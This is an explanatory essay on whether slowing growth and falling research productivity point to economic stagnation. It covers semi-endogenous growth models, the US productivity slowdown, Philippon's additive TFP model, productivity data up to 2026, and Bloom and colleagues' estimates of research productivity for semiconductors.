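# Slowing growth and falling research productivity as evidence for economic stagnation

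## The question and the growth model behind it

Economists who study long-run growth ask what determines how fast living standards rise. In the richest countries, that rate has been surprisingly steady. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the fact that GDP per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Economists usually treat the United States as the frontier economy, meaning one that is at the leading edge of technology and cannot grow by copying richer countries.

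The effort that goes into finding new technology has increased greatly. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website, quotes figures that Jones published in 1995. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose about fivefold, from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987, but growth per person did not rise with it. This is puzzling if researchers produce ideas and ideas produce growth.

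Two opposite forecasts start from these facts. In one, each further percentage gain in productivity takes more researchers than the last, the supply of researchers stops growing when population does, and growth fades. In the other, machines take over research, the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people, and growth becomes faster than any on record. Some writers consider both outcomes possible. Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, expects eventual stagnation unless something like advanced AI arrives, which he thinks could lead to an explosion of innovation. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded that stagnation and explosive growth are both plausible.

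The answer matters to longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics already threaten civilisation. If technology stopped advancing, the world would live with those threats for longer. The cumulative risk of catastrophe would grow, and the inventions that might remove the danger would never come. Very fast growth also worries longtermists, because a century of technological change within ten years would leave governments little time to react. The philosopher Will MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he takes seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid increase in AI capabilities with technological change soon after. Open Philanthropy's staff asked more narrowly whether economics gave grounds to dismiss the prospect of AI that speeds up world growth about tenfold this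 century, and Davidson found that it did not.

### Slowdown, stagnation and explosive growth

Stagnation means that growth in frontier income per person falls close to zero and stays there, whereas in a slowdown growth is lower than before but still clearly positive. If growth in income per person fell from 2 percent to 1 percent a year, incomes would double every 70 years instead of every 35. At 0.1 percent, doubling would take about seven centuries. Many writers use "stagnation" for any fall in the growth rate. Davidson also uses the word loosely, to include the gradual decline in growth that he expects as population growth slows, so his finding that stagnation is plausible is not a forecast of zero growth.

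By explosive growth he means growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. A companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), notes that the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent it would double every two or three years. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* uses a similar measure, about ten times the growth rates common in today's frontier economies. One of the debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* calculated that ten years of 20 percent growth in income per person would bring about as much progress as 90 years at 2 percent.

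These definitions concern the speed of growth, so an economy that grew at a constant 30 percent would qualify. In some models, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a separate and much stronger claim.

### Total factor productivity

An economy can produce more because it has more machines and buildings, because more people work, or because it gets more out of both. In the 1950s Robert Solow found a way to measure the last of these by subtraction. As *Draft for comment* explains, he wrote output Y as a function of capital K, labour L and a multiplier A:

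Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of income. Statisticians can estimate everything in the equation except A, so the growth of A is whatever remains:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, and α is one third, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for two thirds of a point. The remaining growth, about 1.3 points, is attributed to A, which economists call total factor productivity, or TFP. When Solow applied this method to the United States between 1909 and 1949, he attributed 87.5 percent of the rise in output per worker to technical factors and 12.5 percent to capital. The result surprised economists, who were used to thinking of growth as the accumulation of capital.

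Growth researchers use TFP to measure technology largely because nobody can count ideas in common units. It is a poor proxy, partly because it also changes when an economy puts its workers and capital to better or worse use. Jones (2021), in the working-paper version of *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, mentions Italy and Spain, where TFP fell for two decades. Neither country's stock of ideas shrank, so he infers that labour and capital had moved into less productive uses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts software and research as capital and subtracts their contribution when it calculates TFP, which removes part of the innovation that economists want to measure. Finally, an invention affects TFP only after firms have put it to wide use, so weak TFP growth may reflect problems at any stage from research to adoption.

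### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Solow's model did not explain where A comes from. Romer (1990) offered an explanation in *Endogenous Technological Change* that later won him a Nobel Prize. He started from the fact that ideas are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Machines are rival, because two factories cannot use the same one at once. Skills are also rival. A person's ability to add is tied to that person, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. By contrast, a design costs almost nothing to copy once it exists.

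Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design, 20,000 hours, and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, it would have produced three times the storage with twice the inputs. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, meaning that output more than doubles when all inputs, including ideas, double.

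Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person. Jones points out that a million workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once. If the population grows and the amount of capital does not, each person has less capital to work with, while everyone can still use the whole stock of ideas.

Nonrivalry raises the question of why any firm would pay for research that others can use for nothing. Romer answers that patents and similar protections let an inventor keep rivals from selling the same product. Other inventors can still read the patent and learn from it, so the inventor never gets the whole benefit, and later researchers build on the idea.

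### From researchers to growth

Jones's version of the model takes only a few lines. A fixed share s of the population L does research, so research effort is R = sL, and everybody else makes goods. Output depends on their labour and on the stock of ideas A:

output = A^σ × (1 − s) × L

The exponent σ (sigma) measures how strongly ideas raise output. Dividing output by population gives income per person, A^σ × (1 − s). This expression does not include population size, so a larger population raises income per person only by finding more ideas.

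How many more depends on the idea production function:

growth of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers add to the growth of knowledge at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles that growth. If λ is one half, doubling their number raises it by only 41 percent, because many of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how fast proportional improvements become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is 1, the same number of researchers achieves half the percentage growth once the stock of knowledge has doubled. If β is zero, past discoveries don't affect the percentage growth they can achieve.

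Long-run growth follows in two steps. Knowledge can grow at a steady rate only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant, which means that the growth of R^λ has to offset the growth of A^β exactly. If population and therefore the number of researchers grow at a rate n, knowledge has to grow at λn/β. Income per person grows σ times as fast:

g = λσn/β = γn

The term γ (gamma) combines the three exponents into one number, the percentage by which long-run income per person rises when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent. If γ were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, population growth of 1 percent a year would sustain growth in income per person of half a percent a year, and a constant population would sustain none.

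The equation describes the frontier as a whole. Jones notes that nobody believes Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through ideas from its own researchers, and a country's population growth is a weak predictor of its own prospects when ideas cross borders.

Jones thinks better researchers can take the place of more researchers only up to a point. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of it raise each researcher's productivity by a fixed multiple, and once all researchers have twenty years, the gains stop. For quality to grow forever, a child whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that.

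### One doubling of researchers

Models with β equal to zero belong to fully endogenous growth theory, and models with β above zero belong to semi-endogenous growth theory. A thought experiment shows how they differ. The number of researchers doubles overnight and then stays constant. For simplicity, λ and σ equal 1, and knowledge is growing by 1 percent a year just before the doubling.

In both theories growth jumps to 2 percent. With β at zero it stays there forever, with no further increase in the number of researchers. With β at 1 (again a value chosen for convenience, not an estimate) it starts to fall immediately. Jones's appendix solves the equation for any history of research. In this case the solution is that knowledge rises each year by the same absolute amount, 2 percent of its starting level, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total as knowledge accumulates.

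| Years after the doubling | Growth, β = 0 | Knowledge, β = 0 | Growth, β = 1 | Knowledge, β = 1 | Knowledge, β = 1, without the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.0 | 2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2% | 2.7 | 1% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2% | 7.4 | 0.67% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 2% | 54.6 | 0.4% | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The larger β is, the faster the boost fades. Growth falls to half its initial 2 percent after 100 years when β is one half, after 50 years when β is 1, and after 25 years when β is 2. In all three cases growth tends to zero, so the economy eventually stagnates, although income never stops rising.

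### Level effects

With β at 1, the extra researchers still make knowledge a third higher after 50 years than it would have been without them, and half as high again after a century. Knowledge approaches double the level it would otherwise have reached, but never exceeds it. Economists call this a level effect, a change that raises income but not the long-run growth rate. The same happens when the population is growing. If a society moves a larger share of its people into research and keeps them there, growth rises and then falls back towards γn, leaving income on a permanently higher path with the same slope as the old one.

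Growth can take a very long time to fall back to its long-run rate. Jones calculates how long an economy takes to get halfway there from its initial rate. Suppose that knowledge is growing by 2 percent a year and the long-run rate is 1 percent. Growth falls to 1.5 percent after 8 years if β is 5, but takes 41 years if β is 1.

Level effects fade slowly, which makes the historical record hard to interpret. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, pointed out that rising schooling and research intensity should have made U.S. growth temporarily high, yet the graph of American income looks like that of an economy already on its long-run path. Successive level effects can produce this pattern. If the share of people in research rises every year, each boost to growth arrives before the last has faded, and together they can look like a steady trend. The share cannot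 rise above 100 percent, so the boosts cannot continue forever, which is why Jones warned that growth could eventually drop to about 0.3 percent a year.

### The older notation

Earlier papers state the idea production function in absolute units of knowledge instead of percentages:

yearly addition to A = R^λ × A^φ

Dividing both sides by A gives the other version, with β = 1 − φ (phi). In fully endogenous theory, φ = 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help today's researchers, so the same number of researchers adds more units of knowledge than before, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate. When φ is below 0, the same number of researchers adds fewer units than before.

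In the literature, "ideas are getting harder to find" covers both of these cases, and the phrase has misled many readers. *Draft for comment* gives the example of a company whose sales double every year. One year it has five salespeople who each sell $1 million, and the next year it has ten who each sell the same amount. If the company divided its growth rate by its number of salespeople, it would conclude that "sales productivity" had fallen by half. Economists define research productivity in the same way, as the growth rate of TFP divided by research effort, so a decline in it does not show that the average scientist discovers less than before.

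### Whether growth can last without more researchers

Romer set β to zero and wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made the assumption because it simplified the mathematics and because he knew of no evidence from recent history that research opportunities were diminishing, though he added that theory could not settle the matter.

With β at zero, economic growth rises with the number of researchers, so a steadily expanding research staff should produce ever faster growth. The number of researchers did grow during the twentieth century, but growth did not keep accelerating. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit this record. The modified model is called "semi-endogenous" because growth still comes from research, but its long-run rate depends only on quantities that economists usually take as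 given from outside the model, mainly population growth. In this model, research subsidies affect the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

Many economists disliked that conclusion, and several looked for a way around it. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviews their proposal. As population grows, so does the number of different products, and researchers spread themselves over more product lines. If the number of products grows exactly in step with population, each line keeps the same number of researchers, β can be zero within every line, and growth neither accelerates nor dies out when population stops growing. Jones objects that the match has to be exact. If products multiply more slowly than people, the accelerating growth comes back. If they multiply faster, each line has fewer and fewer researchers, until only population growth is left to drive income. Davidson considers a 2020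 model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which market incentives create new firms at the right pace, so economists don't have to assume the balance. He gives it some credit, but the number of firms in the model grows faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with the concentration in many markets.

Fully endogenous theory in its basic form needs a similar coincidence, that β is exactly zero. With a constant number of researchers, growth dies away if β is slightly above zero and accelerates without limit if β is slightly below. Semi-endogenous theory works for a range of values of β, but it requires population to grow at a constant percentage rate, and critics have asked whether that is any less arbitrary. Jones replies that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, and that nothing comparable holds for ideas or schooling. This explains why a population would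 naturally grow in percentage terms, but not why the percentage should stay the same, and the United Nations projects that it will fall through this century. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75 percent to population growth being the ultimate explanation of the past century's steady growth, and for that reason he expects growth to slow.

Case studies of research productivity have tried to measure how large β is. A value above zero does not by itself bring stagnation. *Draft for comment* observes that if ideas getting harder to find had been the only force, growth would have been slowing for centuries, and it was not. Under the equation, steady growth requires research effort to keep growing, which until now has meant more people, or a larger share of them, in research. With a constant human workforce, the equation implies that growth slows, but if machines could do the research, R would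 no longer depend on n and growth could accelerate.

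## Two percent growth since 1870 and the slowdown after 1970

At 2 percent a year, income per person grows almost twentyfold in 150 years, and American income has grown by close to that much. On a logarithmic graph, where constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, Davidson finds that the United States clearly departed from the line only once, during the Great Depression of the 1930s. Growth was less regular in England and in western Europe as a whole.

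Averages over long periods vary more than the graph suggests. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated that American output per person grew 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.4 percent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.8 percent from 1970 to 2014. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, varied more, growing 1.8, 2.8 and 1.6 percent a year over the same periods. The two measures differ because hours worked per person changed. Between 1920 and 1970 hours per person fell, so Americans took part of their productivity gains as leisure. After 1970 more women took paid jobs and the baby-boom generation reached working age, so hours per person rose and incomes kept growing fairly well while productivity growth slowed. Income per person since 1970 therefore makes technological progress look steadier than it was. Hours per person can't keep rising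 indefinitely, because the share of people in work has a ceiling.

### Two slowdowns and a recovery

Productivity growth fell around 1973, recovered in the mid-1990s and fell again about ten years later. The table shows annual US growth rates for output per hour in private business and for TFP. The TFP figures are Gordon's, and his periods start and end at slightly different dates.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
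|---|---|---|
| Postwar years to 1973 | above 3% | 1.9% (1920–1970) |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% | 1.0% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Late 2019 to late 2025 | 2.2% | – |

The recovery came with heavy investment in computers and the internet. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, found that the second slowdown began before the recession of 2007 to 2009, so the recession cannot have caused it. The slowdown occurred mainly in industries that produce information technology or use it heavily. He concluded that growth had returned to its pace of 1973 to 1995. That pace had held for three of the previous four decades, so the years from 1995 to 2004 look like the exception. A Cato Institute volume on the slowdown adds that industries producing information technology have accounted for most TFP growth since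 the 1970s, though they make up only 2.5 percent of output. TFP growth lost part of its main source when firms moved much of that production abroad.

### Catch-up in Europe and Japan

Western Europe and Japan grew much faster than the United States after 1945, and much of that growth came from adopting technology that American firms already used. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) expresses yearly TFP gains in all three as a percentage of the American level of 1947. From 1947 to 1990, the countries that now form the euro area gained 3.7 percent of that level each year, Japan 2.9 percent and the United States 2.3 percent. From 1991 to 2019, the euro area gained 1.6 percent, Japan 1.2 percent and the United States 2.7 percent.

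Growth in Europe and Japan was bound to slow once they had less left to copy, and that slowdown is little evidence of a slowdown at the technological frontier. But the end of catch-up should have lowered their growth only to the American rate, and it fell well below that. Denmark and Sweden kept pace with the United States after 1990, so the problem was not common to all rich countries. Because the figures for the euro area and Japan reflect both the end of catch-up and local troubles, the American figures are better evidence of whether technology itself has slowed.

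### Gordon, Cowen and Vollrath

Gordon attributes the American slowdown to the end of a wave of inventions that could happen only once. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemicals and the telephone changed almost every part of daily life. Most of these date from the late nineteenth century, and households and firms took until about 1970 to adopt them fully. In Gordon's view, computers have mostly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, a narrower part of life.

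In *The Great Stagnation*, Tyler Cowen (2011) compared the sources of past growth to low-hanging fruit. The United States had plenty of free land, technologies that were easy to exploit, and many bright children with little schooling, who gained a great deal from getting more. Once Americans had used up these advantages, growth became harder. Cowen expected new technologies to end the slowdown eventually.

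Dietrich Vollrath's *Fully Grown* (2020) examines why growth in American income per person fell from about 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1 percent between 2000 and 2016. Vollrath attributes roughly 0.8 of the lost 1.25 percentage points to slower growth in human capital, as the population aged, a smaller share of it worked, and schooling rose more slowly. He attributes another 0.2 points to the shift of spending from goods to services, where productivity usually rises slowly, and most of the rest to workers and businesses moving less often. People had smaller families because they were richer, and spent more on services because goods had become cheap, so he regards most of the slowdown as a result of economic success. If he is right, the slowdown since 2000 is little evidence on whether technological progress is running out.

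### Why growth fell so suddenly in 1973

If ideas become harder to find gradually, growth should also decline gradually. If the number of researchers had stopped growing in 1973, when knowledge was growing by 2 percent a year, that growth rate would have taken about 17 years to halve, even with β at 3, Jones's rough estimate for the American economy as a whole. But the number of researchers kept rising, and growth in output per hour still halved within a few years. Either something else must have changed quickly, or a temporary factor had been holding growth above its trend and then ended.

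The slowdown coincided with a rough quadrupling of oil prices in 1973 and 1974, but productivity growth stayed low for almost a decade after prices collapsed in 1986. In an earlier paper, *Roads to Prosperity?* (1999), Fernald pointed to the interstate highways, which the United States built mainly in the 1950s and 1960s. Industries that used many vehicles gained most from the new roads, and their productivity growth slowed most after 1973. A second highway network would not have brought the same gain, so the interstates are a small, well-documented example of the one-off waves that Gordon describes.

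Gordon's account fits the timing of the slowdown better than Cowen's or Vollrath's, since a country can finish wiring its houses and paving its main roads. But people adopted the great inventions over many decades, so one would expect their effect to fade gradually. Economists can also identify a wave of invention with confidence only after it has passed, so Gordon's theory is a poor guide to whether another is coming. The free land in Cowen's account had largely gone by the 1890s, eighty years before the slowdown, and the average schooling of American workers kept rising long after 1973 as older, less educated people retired. Vollrath does not set out to explain the 1973 slowdown, and his causes could not do so. Spending was already moving towards services before it, and kept moving that way through the recovery of the 1990s.

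The fall in growth in 1973 is weak evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Stronger evidence is that growth did not rise while the number of researchers multiplied, which would be just as puzzling if growth had stayed at its 1960s rate. The recovery after 1995 shows that two decades of slow growth need not mean a permanent decline. Some economists attribute part of the slowdown that followed this recovery to weaker competition, which is unrelated to the supply of ideas.

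### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon argues that American TFP has not slowed. He thinks it grows by a constant amount each year, whereas economists since Solow have assumed that it normally grows by a constant percentage. If TFP in 1947 equals 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. This was a gain of 2.45 percent in 1947 but only about 1.2 percent by 1988, when TFP had doubled.

To test the idea, he fitted both models to the years from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict TFP from 1984 to 2019. Both models fitted the earlier period equally well, but the constant-percentage model predicted far too much growth in the later one, while the constant-amount model stayed close to the actual figures. He also made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries, using data from 1890 to 2019 and updating the trend each year. The constant-percentage model's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than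 the constant-amount model's.

Income grows faster than TFP, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. With a capital share α of 0.3, the value in Philippon's main data, output per hour eventually grows 1/(1 − α), or about 1.4, times as fast as TFP. Extending his constant additions gives these growth rates:

| Year | TFP (1947 = 1) | TFP growth | Growth in output per hour |
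|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 1973 | 1.64 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 2050 | 3.52 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 2100 | 4.75 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

In Philippon's model, percentage growth tends to zero so slowly that growth in output per hour would take more than a thousand years to fall to 0.1 percent. The yearly gain in dollars gets larger, because capital accumulates alongside technology. Around 2010 it was about $1,560 per full-time worker. The model therefore predicts a slowdown this century, not stagnation. Using a second set of data, Philippon forecasts that American income per person will rise by 59 percent between 2020 and 2060, whereas the constant-percentage model predicts that it will double.

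If productivity grows by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, some of the slowdown after 1973 is expected, but not all of it. Constant amounts imply average growth in output per hour of about 2.7 percent from 1947 to 1973, 1.8 percent from 1973 to 1995 and 1.5 percent from 1995 to 2004. Actual growth in private business, which tends to be higher than in the whole economy, fell more steeply in the 1970s and then rose in the 1990s. Philippon accepts that TFP can deviate from its linear trend for years at a time.

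He also imagines that the productivity boom of the 1930s, which he links to electricity, had come twenty years earlier. American output per hour would now be twice as high if productivity grows by a constant percentage, but about 15 percent higher if it grows by a constant amount, which he finds much more believable. This is a good argument against fully endogenous theory, but not against semi-endogenous theory, in which the benefit of a head start also fades.

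### Replies to Philippon

One objection was that Philippon's model might have done well because of the size of the swings in growth and not because of the trend. Percentage growth rates varied much more before the Second World War than after it, and a model with constant additions accounts for this without any extra assumption. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested this objection. It initially gave the constant-percentage model a 90 percent probability, then adjusted the odds each year according to how well each model had forecast TFP ten years ahead. It also let the trend drift in both models, so the constant-percentage model could adapt to a slowdown. The odds barely moved until the 1970s. By 2022, when the data end, they overwhelmingly favoured constant additions, even when the size of the swings could change between periods.

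This is strong evidence against steady percentage growth in TFP, but it does not establish that TFP follows a straight line. The test compared only two models, and Jones and colleagues say they could not reject others that curve upwards less strongly than the constant-percentage one. In a later version of the paper, they describe American TFP as "conditionally additive" and the international data as consistent with that.

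The linear model also needs occasional breaks, when the slope of the line changes. Philippon finds that the yearly addition in the United States became much larger around 1930, and British data point to earlier breaks in the late 1600s and around 1830. He links most of these breaks to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that many industries can use. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the evidence for recent decades but calls the model incomplete because it does not explain how often breaks occur or how large they are. Philippon suggests that the chance of a break is 0.5 to 1 percent each year, but a constant chance does not explain why growth sped up so much over the centuries. A forecast for 2100 also depends heavily on whether another break occurs before then.

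The model also leaves out the growing number of researchers. If β were 1, a constant number of researchers would produce constant additions, but research effort rose many times over during the period. If this growing effort produced only the same yearly addition, β must be greater than 1, and the additions would shrink if the number of researchers stopped growing. Future growth could therefore be slower than a straight line suggests, even if the line describes the past well. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

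### Whether the statistics miss growth

Growth may also have continued at its earlier pace without being fully measured, because statisticians struggle to value better phones, new software and free online services. This could explain the measured slowdown only if the error grew over the same period, since a constant error would understate growth by the same amount in every period.

Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, tested whether the slowdown that began around 2004 only appears in the statistics because they miss the value of digital technology. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. Existing estimates of what the internet and related technologies are worth to consumers, beyond what they pay, are far smaller. Productivity also slowed in dozens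 of other countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology a country produced or used, which is hard to explain if the missing output is digital.

Philippe Aghion and four co-authors (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, estimated a more specific error in the official growth figures. When a product disappears from the shops, statisticians often assume that the quality-adjusted price of its replacement changed by as much as the prices of products that stayed on sale. If the replacement is a bigger improvement than that, the official figures overstate inflation and understate growth. Using the market share that existing businesses lost to new ones, they estimated that the error understated growth by about half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013. The missing growth was less than 0.2 points larger in 2006 to 2013 than in the preceding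 decade, while measured growth fell by about 1.7 points. Correcting the error therefore raises growth throughout the period but removes only about a tenth of the slowdown.

Better measurement might even make the long-run slowdown look worse. Gordon argues that official figures understated growth by more before 1970 than they do now, because they included little or none of the benefit from electric light, running water and the fall in infant deaths.

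### Productivity up to late 2026

Growth forecasts made during the second slowdown were low. A paper from the San Francisco Fed (2016) predicted American GDP per person would grow by well under 1 percent a year in the longer run. It assumed productivity would grow at about its usual pace since 1973, but noted that another surge from information technology could make growth higher.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that US output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year from late 2019 to the end of 2025, up from about 1.5 percent a year in the previous business cycle. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, though the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes that one quarter's pace lasts a whole year, so it varies a great deal from quarter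 to quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than in the third quarter of 2025. That is good by the standards of the years after 2004, but slightly below the average since 2019 and well below the rates of the late 1990s. So far the American figures show a moderate recovery and no sign of an acceleration during 2026.

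British productivity has improved as well. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour was 2.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as output rose 2.0 percent and hours worked fell 0.5 percent. Output per hour has risen 8.8 percent since 2019, or only a little over 1 percent a year. Britain's statistics office has adopted a new way of estimating hours, which shows faster productivity growth than its old survey did.

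Revisions to productivity data can matter as much as the first estimates. The Productivity Institute reported that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, with output up 5.4 percent and hours up 0.5 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised the productivity figure to 5.2 percent. In the same release, it raised its estimate of productivity growth over the whole business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, partly because Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated.

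Even with accurate figures, a new trend in productivity growth would take years to detect. In their 1996 report, written just as productivity was speeding up, the White House's economic advisers extrapolated from the previous two decades and predicted growth of 1.2 percent a year until 2002, less than half of what followed. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because growth varies so much from year to year. Philippon finds that annual TFP growth since the Second World War has typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points around its trend. As a rough estimate, if each year's variation is independent of the last, the uncertainty in an average over n years is 1.5/√n points. A 1-point rise in the trend is then twice as large as the uncertainty after nine years, and a half-point rise only after 36. The improvement since 2019, about 0.7 points over the previous cycle, would take around 18 years to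 reach the same threshold, and the pandemic disrupted the first few. A jump to explosive growth would be obvious within a year or two.

### What a steady rate can prove

Growth near 2 percent for a century and a half is a good reason to expect similar growth over the next ten or twenty years, but much weaker evidence about growth in 2100. Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out a later increase, because growth had risen a lot before then and economists do not fully understand why. Without a well-supported explanation of the steady rate, he thinks it would be strange to exclude another rise. The same argument applies to a fall. Growth can stay constant because nothing important is changing or because two large changes offset each other, and the growth rate alone does not show which.

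Jones and colleagues calculated, for example, what their two models would have forecast for American TFP growth using only the data available at the time. With data from before the 1930s, when growth had been slow and fairly steady for several decades, both models predicted far too little growth for the 1950s. The earlier growth rates showed no sign of the change. Under semi-endogenous theory, it is more useful to know how much research effort has had to increase to maintain growth than to know past growth rates.

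## Case studies of research productivity

The number of American researchers multiplied after 1950, but growth did not rise with it. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, turned this mismatch into a general test of models in which a lasting change in some variable, such as the investment rate or the number of researchers, permanently changes the growth rate. US growth rates have had no large lasting changes, so such a model can be right only if the variable has had none either, or if something else cancelled its effect. Jones concluded that many models fail this test, including some in which research drives growth and some in which capital investment alone can sustain it.

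*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity for the whole American economy and for particular products, industries and firms. In almost every case, research effort had risen and research productivity had fallen. The working paper of the same title (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method and a full range of estimates.

### Turning spending into researchers

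If β is zero, as in fully endogenous theory, research productivity should stay constant. To test this, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. If a graduate earns $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 researchers, whether the money goes on salaries or microscopes. Adjusting the spending only for inflation would have biased the test. In a growing economy, the same number of researchers can afford more equipment every year, so inflation-adjusted spending would rise and research productivity would seem to fall even if β were zero. Wages rise as the economy grows, so dividing by them removes this effect.

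They also set λ to 1, which assumes that researchers do not duplicate each other's work. In an appendix, they repeat the main calculations with λ at three quarters, and the declines become smaller but do not disappear.

### The American economy since the 1930s

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure the output of research by TFP growth in each decade. For the years since 1950, they add back the contribution of research, which the official figures leave out. Their measure of research effort covers all investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

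Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3 percent a year, and Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. If TFP growth had stayed the same, the rise in effort alone would have lowered research productivity by a factor of 23. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. Effort grew at about the same rate as the older count of scientists and engineers, which rose fivefold over 37 years, or a little over 4 percent a year.

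According to the paper's best-known estimate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. The arithmetic is roughly right. A decline of 5.1 percent a year halves research productivity in a little under 14 years, and the 5.3 percent decline in the working paper's summary table halves it in 13.

The 13-year halving time depends on TFP growth, because under the idea production function, accumulating knowledge lowers research productivity. Halving takes 13 years when TFP grows by about 1.5 percent a year, as American TFP did on average, but would take about 20 years at 1 percent. The decline was also uneven. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s because TFP growth recovered strongly, but in the 2000s it was still an eighth of its 1960s level.

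### Why national totals were not enough

National totals would exaggerate the fall in research productivity if researchers were spread over ever more products, as in the models that Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young proposed in the late 1990s. If an economy had ten times as many researchers as before and ten times as many products, research productivity measured from the totals would fall tenfold even though no product had become harder to improve. To test this, economists have to count the researchers working on a single product and measure how fast that product improves.

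Data on existing products can miss growth that comes from new ones. Every existing technology might get harder to improve while new ones, such as electricity and then the semiconductor, arrive often enough to keep growth going. Bloom and colleagues answer this objection with national figures. In the extreme case where all growth comes from new products, the productivity of research into them equals total factor productivity growth divided by the total number of researchers, and that ratio fell 41-fold.

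The remaining alternative explanation is that all the extra researchers went into improving existing products, while those looking for new ones stayed constant in number and were no less productive than before. Bloom and colleagues accept that this is possible, but know of no model in which it would happen in an economy with a growing population.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, lasted for more than four decades.

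Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. The growth rate of chip density stayed roughly the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

The 18-fold figure depends on which spending counts. Firms such as IBM and Samsung do many kinds of research, and Intel moved into other fields over time. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8 percent in 2010. When the researchers counted only the share of each firm's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, research productivity fell eightfold. On a broader definition, it fell 26-fold. Counting Intel alone would have given a 347-fold fall, but that figure is meaningless because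 Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. It illustrates the most serious danger in studies of this kind, which is that data that omit much of the early research make effort seem to rise faster than it did.

The value of β follows from the condition for steady growth in the idea production function, with λ at 1:

growth of research effort = β × growth of chip density

6.8 percent = β × 35 percent

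β ≈ 0.2

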